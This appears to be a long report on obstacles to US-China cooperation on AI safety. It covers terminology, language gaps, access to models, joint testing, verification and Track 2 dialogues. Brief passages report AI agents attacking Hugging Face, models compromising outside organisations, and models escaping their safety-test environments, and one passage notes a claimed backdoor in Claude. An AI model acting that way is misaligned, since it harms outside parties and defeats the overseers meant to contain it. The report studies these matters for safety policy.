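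Sometimes the two governments use the same words and mean different things. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that the White House adopted Xi's new phrase "constructive strategic stability" for the relationship as a whole. Scholars at a Chinese state think tank applied the phrase to AI the same month, according to AI Safety in China. The Brookings glossary defines "strategic stability" much more narrowly, as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational reason to start using military force. An American arms controller and a Chinese diplomat could both endorse "strategic stability" without agreeing on much.

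Vague wording can help settle a diplomatic dispute, but it doesn't suit a warning about a runaway AI system, because the people who receive the warning must act on it within hours. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and China held the American plane's 24 crew members until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death. Chinese officials presented the letter to their public as an apology, while American officials told theirs that it wasn't.

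### Who reads whose language

Chinese pupils study English, and Chinese AI researchers publish much of their best work in it. The 390 papers that Tsinghua researchers co-wrote for NeurIPS in 2025 were all in English. No comparable body of American AI research exists in Chinese.

There seems to be no public count of American AI policy specialists who read Chinese, so the language gap has to be estimated from other figures. In the 2022–23 academic year, American universities enrolled about 290,000 Chinese students, while only a few hundred Americans studied in China for credit. That year exaggerates the difference because China's borders were closed to most visitors until January 2023, but even before the pandemic the American figure was only about 11,000. Although most of these students never work on AI policy, the difference is so large that an average Chinese delegation probably includes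 many more people who can read the other side's documents than an American one does.

The two teams' glossaries fit this pattern. Brookings published its definitions in English only, while Tsinghua's centre published in both languages.

A Chinese specialist can read what American officials say to American audiences, including their threats, while an American who reads only English sees mostly what Chinese institutions want foreigners to see or what a translator found interesting. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on Chinese-language material, much of it speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. These speeches are better evidence of sincere concern about AI than statements written for foreign conferences, but Americans are more likely to miss them.

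The asymmetry also burdens the Chinese side, because its members usually have to speak in their second language. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues, 2023) measured that kind of burden in an online survey of 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, all of whom had published at least one English-language paper as first author. The sample included Japanese, Spanish, Ukrainian and Bangladeshi researchers, as well as British and Nigerian researchers, whose countries have English as an official language. It included no one from China or the United States.

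Among researchers with only one English-language paper, those from countries with low English proficiency took a median of 91% longer to read a paper in English than native speakers. Those from countries with moderate proficiency took 47% longer. Just over a third of each group had had a paper rejected because of their English, compared with 14% of native speakers. Preparing a talk took 38% longer for the low-proficiency group and 94% longer for the moderate-proficiency group, and this disadvantage did not shrink as careers advanced. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers said they often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks.

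The percentages are people's own estimates of their time, in a field far from AI, so they should not be applied directly to Chinese engineers. The survey may also understate the problem, since it left out anyone who had never managed to publish in English. If the burden is similar in AI talks, a briefing paper that takes an American an hour to read would take some Chinese participants nearly two. Organisers who send it the night before put the Chinese side at a disadvantage. Organisers may also invite the person who speaks the best English when they need the person who ran the tests.

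### Glossaries

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, which run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, have produced the best-known American-Chinese glossaries of AI terms. Each team writes its own definitions, and readers can compare them. The first lists, published in August 2024, dealt mainly with weapons and military command. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In January 2026 they added one more term, "loss of control".

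The method works well for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The American definition requires operators to make informed decisions and know enough about the target to judge whether a strike is lawful. The Chinese experts, who note that the phrase is not an official military term, ask for human confirmation at critical points such as target verification. An officer who approved strikes on a screen without understanding them would not meet the American definition but might meet the Chinese one. This difference matters for the pledge on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described in November.

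The glossaries do not bind any government, and they grow slowly. The American one has no entry for safety, security or alignment, although its definition of loss of control depends on "misalignment". It defines existential risk as permanent harm to at least 20% of the world's population, or the loss of half of global infrastructure or habitable land. Many English speakers use the term for human extinction, which is a much higher threshold. Tsinghua's bilingual text also has an error in its English half. The Chinese warning is about what terrorists could learn if nobody manages the risk effectively, but the English version has "Without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning.

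Some terms also carry political implications that a glossary cannot remove. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. A Chinese official who understands these terms may therefore still refuse to use them.

### Interpreters and translated documents

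A good interpreter can clear up a misunderstanding during the meeting. When a Chinese engineer says *anquan*, the interpreter can ask whether she means accidents or attacks. Chinese also has more precise terms, such as 功能安全 for the functional safety of machines and 网络安全 for cybersecurity. Few interpreters know both diplomacy and machine learning, however, so organisers need to send them papers and a list of terms in advance. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* is a free list for translators. Consecutive interpretation, in which the speaker pauses after each passage, roughly halves what a two-day workshop can cover. Simultaneous interpretation saves that time but leaves little chance to ask what a speaker meant.

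Translated policy documents help Americans who cannot read the originals. Georgetown's CSET has translated many of China's AI standards, and the Chinese government issued the second version of its safety framework in Chinese and English, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Even a faithful translation may puzzle readers. For example, *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), from the European standards project SESEC, lists nine "Ethical Safety Principles", a phrase that means little in ordinary English. Translation also cannot help with documents that China has not released, and CSET says in its *Translation Snapshot* (2025) that the Chinese standards body has become less transparent. CSET also doubts how far companies will follow the body's rules in their rush to build new models.

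Newsletters are quicker and add context. Within weeks of the May summit, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, had summarised the views of three named Chinese scholars and a state think tank. Pekingnology (2026) translated a People's Daily interview in which Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises on AI governance, discussed AI's risks. But readers depend on the editors' choices. Concordia says that its survey of China covers safety but not security, so its readers see the part of *anquan* that most resembles Western concerns. Someone who read only Colville would see mostly censorship, so readers need both for a fair picture.

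### Machine interpretation

By late 2026, machine translation had removed much of the language barrier to reading the other country's documents. An American who reads no Chinese can have a current AI model translate a new Chinese standard within minutes, then ask it how the text uses *anquan* in each clause. It is harder to find out that the document exists and whether anyone in Beijing takes it seriously.

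Live speech is more difficult. Ordinary meeting software, such as Microsoft Teams, can interpret aloud between English and Mandarin, and this is probably good enough for introductions and logistics. No known public test has measured how well such systems handle a technical argument about AI risk. They tend to translate the Chinese word that can mean "safety" or "security" as one or the other in fluent English, so listeners get no sign that there was a choice. Users can instruct some systems to flag doubtful words, but they have to know about the problem first.

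Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. A Chinese delegation will not want its private remarks on an American company's servers, and the Americans will feel the same about Alibaba's. An open-weight model running on a computer without an internet connection would avoid this problem. Each side could also bring its own translation system and display both translations. If one screen showed "safe" and the other "secure", the chair would know to stop and ask which was meant.

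## Unequal technical knowledge and access to models

People who understand each other's language may still know very different things about AI models. In US-China talks, officials often know less than the engineers on their own side. American company staff can use unreleased models and read private test results, while Chinese and other Asian participants see only the public versions or none at all. Testers in the two countries also use different methods, so neither side can easily check what the other reports.

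### Officials and engineers

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments make policy and would have to manage a national crisis. Bessent and He Lifeng can commit their governments, but both are economic officials.

Suppose China and the United States agreed to exchange results on whether models can carry out cyberattacks. An engineer would know to ask which version of the model each side had tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it could use and how many attempts it got. If the agreement leaves these questions open, each side can choose the test conditions that suit it. But the engineer cannot commit her government, and her employer may not want her to ask.

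American officials have their own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which describes itself as the US government's main contact with industry for testing commercial AI. China has no single agency like CAISI, so a Chinese negotiator with a technical question would probably have to find the right university or laboratory. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. It would help most if its members briefed the negotiators just before each round of official talks.

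### Unreleased models

American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Tests of these models revealed the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. A Chinese engineer who read the announcement could not judge how capable the models were.

Users can also lose access to released models suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality in real time (Tong, 2026, *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling*). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which the German broadcaster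 DW described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. At the end of June, after Anthropic promised to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, the department lifted the remaining restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

Anyone planning a joint exercise months ahead therefore cannot be sure that foreign participants will be able to use an American model. In *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that such cut-offs make Chinese models look more reliable, which is a fair point, at least about the open-weight ones.

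### Access in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore

American companies' own terms of service decide most questions about where people may use their models.

| | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude (Anthropic)** | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
| **OpenAI's models** | Not supported | Not supported by OpenAI | Supported |
| **Gemini (Google)** | Not offered | Web app open to all users | Available |
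| **Chinese open-weight models** | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download them |

Beijing also keeps foreign models out. It was already blocking ChatGPT when OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in July 2024, which GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* covered. OpenAI's list of supported places in 2026 still omitted the mainland, Hong Kong and Macau.

Anthropic has the strictest rules. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company that is more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad could use Claude for distillation. A clearer version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It excludes anyone in an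 unsupported region, as well as the staff of companies headquartered there, wherever they are. The policy also covers Claude accessed through another company's cloud service, according to *Claude 新版地區政策明日生效 香港用家明文不獲支援 海外公司員工亦受限制* (森焱, 2026), an article on the Hong Kong site unwire.hk.

At a workshop in Singapore, an American participant could use Claude on her laptop, but an engineer from Hangzhou could not because of where her employer is based. In Hong Kong, neither could use it. Anthropic's policy does not specify how it applies to people on short visits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that account holders may have trouble logging in while they travel.

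The American physicist Edward Witten seems to have had this problem on 17 November, during a lecture at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. 森焱 (2026), in *菲爾茲獎物理學家科大演講開 Claude 遇地區限制 香港不在支援名單*, describes pictures on social media that show a message on the lecture screen saying Claude was not available in his region. Two weeks earlier, Witten had posted a paper thanking Claude Opus 5.5 for help with many details. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, reported in June that JPMorgan had also removed Claude from the tools its Hong Kong staff may use because of the licensing terms.

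OpenAI and Google are more willing to sell to Chinese companies abroad. Both confirmed in July 2026 that they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, even though the Pentagon lists the parent companies as having military ties (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). The sales are legal because American export controls target particular organisations and places rather than the technology itself (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026). An Alibaba employee in Singapore may therefore be able to use OpenAI's models at work but not Claude.

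Hong Kong has more access to American models than OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists suggest. Google announced in March that it would open Gemini to everyone in the city, according to Caixin's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). In 2024 Microsoft said its Hong Kong customers could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

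*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) names Ant Group and ByteDance among the Chinese companies said to have got around the restrictions by using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. An engineer at such a company could learn a good deal about Claude, but she could hardly present her tests at a workshop with Anthropic staff, because she would be admitting that her company had broken the terms.

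### How open weights make access lopsided

American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it on their own computers, examine its internal workings and strip out its safeguards to see what it can do without them. Chinese testers can at most send questions to the best American models through a company's servers and read the answers. Open weights still leave some things hidden, such as the training data, the developer's private tests and any stronger unreleased model.

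American companies have benefited from this openness in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them, according to Xiao.

A Chinese open-weight model is also the most practical subject for a joint test, since both teams can hold identical copies. But testing only Chinese models would expose only those models' weaknesses, so the Chinese team could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a few days of supervised access to an American model.

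### What each country tests and publishes

CAISI publishes detailed assessments of Chinese models. In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI compares American and Chinese models on 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combines the results on a scale where a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of similar tasks, a model 200 points ahead should solve three-quarters of them.

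Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, and CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

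CAISI has a mandate to assess "adversary AI systems", and Chinese readers may distrust an office that describes their country's models this way. But CAISI has also praised GLM-5.2, which suggests that it does more than look for faults.

No Chinese state body is known to publish comparable reports on American models. China's compulsory *anquan* tests apply only to services offered at home. But some Chinese researchers look for the dangers that worry Americans. In July 2025, for example, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published results of testing Chinese and foreign models for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Xiao says the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have also begun to emphasise safety evaluation in public.

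The leading American companies usually publish a long safety report with each major model, covering topics such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. Chinese companies tend to publish more about what their models do well and less about dangerous abilities. They may run tests without publishing the results, so the difference in testing is probably smaller than the difference in publication. The US government also reviews American models before release, under a scheme that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls only nominally voluntary. Chinese experts see only what the companies or the government choose to publish from these reviews.

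### A cyber test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), before Moonshot had released the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post story. In 41 tasks from one benchmark, a model tries to make a target computer run any command the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 succeeded in none of them, while leading American models succeeded in 20.

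A laboratory in Beijing that wants to check this can run Kimi K3, but without the same tasks, software and settings, it cannot tell whether a different score reflects the model or the test. With these, it could confirm the 32.2%, but it would also need the American models to check the 44-point gap, which matters most politically.

Test settings alone can produce very different scores for the same model. If a model has a 5% chance of completing each task on one attempt, a team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 5%. A team that allows 20 independent attempts and counts a task as completed if any of them succeeds will report about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Each team might suspect the other of cheating even though both reported their results honestly.

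Zero successes in 41 tasks also leaves some doubt about the true success rate, which could be as high as about 7% if the tasks are a fair sample. A Beijing team that succeeded in two or three of 41 similar tasks would not have proved the British and American testers wrong.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the security company Irregular's own tests of the model. Kimi K3 made progress on the hardest set of tasks but completed none of them. It was more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. These findings give some support to the government result, though less than a repeat of the same test would.

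The Decoder treated Kimi K3's weak results as support for the distillation accusations. A Chinese company that expects others to use its test scores as evidence against it has little reason to help foreign testers.

Americans face a similar difficulty in assessing the claim in the Chinese vulnerability database that Claude contains a backdoor. Independent experts cannot examine Claude's weights, so they must rely largely on information from the database and Anthropic.

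### What rivals can safely share

The most systematic study of this question is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). It rates four areas of work by whether cooperation would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

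| | Raises capability everywhere | Helps the rival gain ground | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

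Protocols are written procedures and good practice, such as a common format for reporting incidents. They carry little risk because they mostly record what everyone already knows, although governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, which people can use for other purposes. Evaluations can reveal specialist knowledge, since writing a good test for biological weapons requires knowing something about making them.

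Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals, but they do not advise against cooperating on the other two. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they did not try to estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. None of them worked at a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rate the risks differently.

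Cooperation on evaluations would have helped with Kimi K3. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals stick to less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. This is safe, but it leaves out the abilities that both governments most want to discuss. The two sides might do better to share the rules of a test while keeping its questions secret. They could agree, for example, always to report the number of attempts, the tools used and whether the safeguards were on. This would count as a protocol and would remove some of the confusion in the example above.

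Laboratories on both sides also need better ways to keep models inside their test environments. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July, and Google's Gemini and Kimi K3 have also gone beyond the intended limits of their safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund. A shared checklist for isolating a test environment would not reveal how well a model can hack.

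The joint test of Kimi K3 is a limited precedent, because Britain and the United States are close allies who already share secrets. China and the United States could start with what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which each side works in parallel towards an agreed goal. The teams would each run the same public test on the same open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, in their own laboratories, and then compare results. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause without entering each other's laboratories.

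### Checking a claim without revealing much

An evaluation is meant to discover something about a model, while verification checks a specific claim that someone has already made. Confirming that a company trained its model on a dataset it has already named would reveal much less than finding out what data it used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance.

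The two sides could check a test result in a similar way. Suppose an American company says that its model failed most of a 300-question test on biological weapons. Before the test, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and the testers publish a fingerprint of the questions. Afterwards, checkers choose 30 questions at random and run them again. If the company had falsified 10% of its answers, the checkers would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of picking at least one false answer. They would see only a tenth of the test and would not need a copy of the model.

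They would still need to know that the company was running the model it had fingerprinted. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that runs agreed software and hides the data from the computer's owner. Early trials suggest that enclaves can keep test questions private, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. These proofs still take a lot of computing power for very large models.

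Both methods require trust in the tools. Chinese officials may not trust an enclave on an American chip, and either side might hide a flaw in software that the two develop together. Bucknall and colleagues recommend publishing the code and paying people who find faults. The two sides would also have to make sure that the weaknesses discovered in December did not affect the cryptography they had chosen. Even a perfect system would show only that the company had reported its results honestly, not that the test was a good one.

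### Whether safety work helps the rival

Critics of cooperation object that safety research often also makes models more capable. When developers used human ratings of answers to train chatbots to be less harmful, the chatbots also became much more useful. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their scores on many tasks. Testers use such techniques to find out the most a model can do, and developers can use them to build a better model.

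The objection is therefore strong for methods that draw more ability out of a model, which an American company would have good reason to keep to itself. It is much weaker for incident forms, containment checklists and digital fingerprints, which do not make a model better at anything. Good containment might let a laboratory run riskier experiments or release a model sooner, but it would also reduce the chance that a Chinese model escapes from a test and attacks an American company.

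Rivals have shared safety technology for similar reasons before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Modern AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the models they protect, so engineers would have to judge whether each one could be shared safely.

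For methods that pass this check, open publication may be easier than a private exchange. A published containment guide would fall outside the American rules on deemed exports, and engineers in Hangzhou could read it without a visa or an account with an American company.

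## How unofficial dialogues work around the obstacles

An engineer in Hangzhou who reads a published containment guide would have to talk to its authors to learn what they tried first or why they left something out. Most of the conversations so far have been unofficial. By June 2026, the scholars and former officials in one Track 2 dialogue on AI had met 14 times, while the two governments had held one round of formal talks.

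### Planning a dialogue

In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) give the most detailed advice on running such meetings. They drew on Cold War conferences, conflict mediation handbooks and their own work in AI governance, but admit they had little experience of AI safety dialogues in particular.

Organisers need money for flights, hotels and interpreters, and they usually get it from private foundations, since a grant from either government would make the other side suspicious. Private donors can also arouse suspicion. The Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957, lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism.

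The next step is choosing the participants. Guest and colleagues recommend people who know how hard the problem is, will look beyond their government's official position, and are well connected to the people the organizers hope to influence. Participants should also know how little power the others may have. If a company scientist argues for caution and her employer releases a risky model the next month, people who thought she could have stopped it will feel deceived.

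Inviting people from other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers. But it can also leave the Chinese participants outnumbered, because seven of the ten countries that publish the most AI research are clear American allies.

Organisers of a dialogue series must decide how many participants to replace for each meeting. New participants create more connections between the two countries, while returning ones trust each other more and already know the rules. Guest and colleagues do not recommend a fixed ratio of new to returning participants. A dialogue about nuclear command probably needs the same people for years, but one about testing methods needs the people who ran the latest tests.

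Guest and colleagues suggest starting with technical questions, which have clearer right answers than political ones, and treating the meeting as a joint inquiry instead of a negotiation. They would mostly avoid discussing military uses of AI, because people tend to think of national security as zero-sum. They also want facilitators to stress that participants speak only for themselves, since officials at home might otherwise suspect them of conducting their own foreign policy. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments that have a dispute with the United States. No court has convicted anyone under it, but politicians still bring it up.

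The organisers also have to find a city that both sides can reach and interpreters who know some machine learning.

### In the room and afterwards

Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule and suggest organisers consider announcing only some participants' names. They don't think organisers could or should hide the names from governments.

A good facilitator supplies facts that some participants lack, points out when people are talking past each other, and comments on how the discussion is going. Peter Jones, an experienced organiser whose handbook the guide draws on, once worked with two groups that each believed its own side's politics were messy and the other's were orderly. Each was waiting for the other to move first, and he broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Chinese and American participants could easily make the same mistake about each other's governments.

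If the whole group gets stuck, a few members with something in common can try to reach agreement separately. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners, for example, might agree where their full delegations could not. In AI talks, the equivalent might be engineers who have all had to keep a model inside its test environment.

Invented scenarios also help. Two former American officials told DefenseScoop (2024), a news site on military technology, that they had used simulations and case studies in a Track 2 series to move their Chinese colleagues "from principles to practice". If a scenario had an AI-guided American drone sink a Chinese fishing boat by mistake, participants who already agreed that humans must stay in control of weapons would still have to say whom they would call, what Beijing would assume, and what evidence would persuade it that the sinking was an accident.

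Reports to governments can be very informal. One former official described debriefing people they knew over a beer and hoping the Chinese participants did something similar. Some organisers also publish a statement. Guest and colleagues think these statements can weaken the belief, common in both countries, that the other side will never take safety seriously.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

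Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Its leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired general who had commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) describe three rounds of a day each, the first in Beijing, the second in Munich in February 2020 and the third online because of the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

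These rounds covered which targets AI weapons should never attack and what data the weapons may use, the South China Morning Post reported. Fu told a forum at Tsinghua that experts thought the weaponisation of AI was inevitable, so countries needed to find a way to govern it. The participants therefore discussed limits on AI weapons, with little expectation of a ban.

This is the subject that Guest and colleagues advise organisers to avoid, yet the dialogue has lasted. One reason may be that participants need to reveal few technical secrets. A retired officer can discuss whether an AI weapon should ever attack a hospital or a nuclear command post without knowing how any company trained its model.

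The two teams had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), and 14 by June 2026, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They met about twice a year, through a pandemic, the balloon crisis and two changes of American president. The meetings continued without Allen after he left Brookings in 2022. At an event in January 2025, Brookings (2025) described "consistent teams" of experts who had met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic.

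In 2024, CISS listed broad points of agreement, such as the need for countries to watch for security risks from AI. The parallel glossaries are more useful because they record disagreements too. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the exercise was "about understanding why we define things differently". Members of both delegations have also written about military AI, for example in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

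In the early summer of 2026, Xiao Qian of CISS and R. David Edelman, a former White House official on the American team, appeared together on a public panel about the dialogue at a United Nations conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics. The panel was apparently separate from the dialogue's private rounds. Edelman told his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass in an interview there, published as *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), that the dialogue happens "in a context not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He said both countries fear an accidental war and non-state actors using AI for hacking or biological attacks.

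Edelman's explanation is plausible, but the dialogue's survival does not prove it. Foundations pay for the meetings and both institutes gain standing from them, so the meetings could continue even if the two governments cared very little about them. The dialogue's survival is better evidence of Beijing's attitude than of Washington's, because Chinese officials often have to approve scholars' trips and so must at least have tolerated the dialogue.

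### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists lead the second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its founders are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum organises the series. Its director, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the guide described above.

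Each meeting has ended in a public statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the first four. The fifth is available in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang founded. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) gives the spending target in the first row.

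| Meeting | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
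| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations and red lines that an international body could help to verify |
| London, April 2026 | Testing before release, delays for models with dangerous hacking skills, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The IDAIS statements had a stable core of signatories, with some new people each time. IDAIS lists 19 signatories for the first statement, 24 for the second, 31 for the third and 32 for the fourth. Six people signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI. Of the 32 who signed the fourth statement, in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement.

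Meeting in China seems to help with travel limits. Three people from Chinese AI companies (Zhipu, ByteDance and the smaller RealAI) signed in Beijing and two in Shanghai, but only one signed in Venice and none at Ditchley Park. These numbers are small, and the Ditchley Park, Beijing and Venice meetings all took place before the reported controls on private AI staff. Company staff may simply find it easier to attend a meeting near home. On the American side, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, while nobody from OpenAI or Google signed at any of the four meetings.

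The earlier statements were mostly about AI systems that escape human control. In London the signatories addressed misuse by criminals and terrorists, and warned that non-state actors with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on danger thresholds and write them into law instead of relying on voluntary promises. They thought testing before release mattered most for open-weight models, and they asked developers of these models to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data.

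Even here, the English and Chinese versions differ. The English text recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", which each country could do alone. In the official Chinese translation, states promise to "work together" (共同努力) on prevention. A Chinese official reading the translation would therefore find a clearer call for cooperation than an American official reading the English.

### Which topics the two countries have in common

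People planning a dialogue can also look for common ground in what each country tells its own citizens and companies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. It leaves out international declarations, which governments write partly for foreign readers.

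The researchers marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them separately judged the overlap between the two countries on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if the countries agreed in part but had important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

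| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Lack of transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| **Moderate** | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Audits; licensing; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

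The strongest agreement is on fairly bland topics such as reliability, which few people anywhere oppose. The countries agreed only in part on dangerous capabilities, a harder and more useful subject. A Chinese state think tank, for instance, tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but it treated this as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American officials were asking whether a model made a chemical attack easier than the internet already did.

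Siddiqui and colleagues recommend four kinds of talks. Governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Standards bodies should take up reliability and adversarial testing, but only for the safety of commercial products. Industry groups working on labelling AI-generated content should include Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. Track 2 participants should discuss newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain level of computing power, or using AI to help evaluate other AI.

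The American half of the comparison soon went out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published a first version of the study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked that order. The researchers acknowledge the problem but expect some continuity between administrations. They were right about non-state actors, which became Bessent's main concern in 2026. They also warn that the topics two countries agree on are not always the ones most worth discussing.

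### Whether the talks change policy

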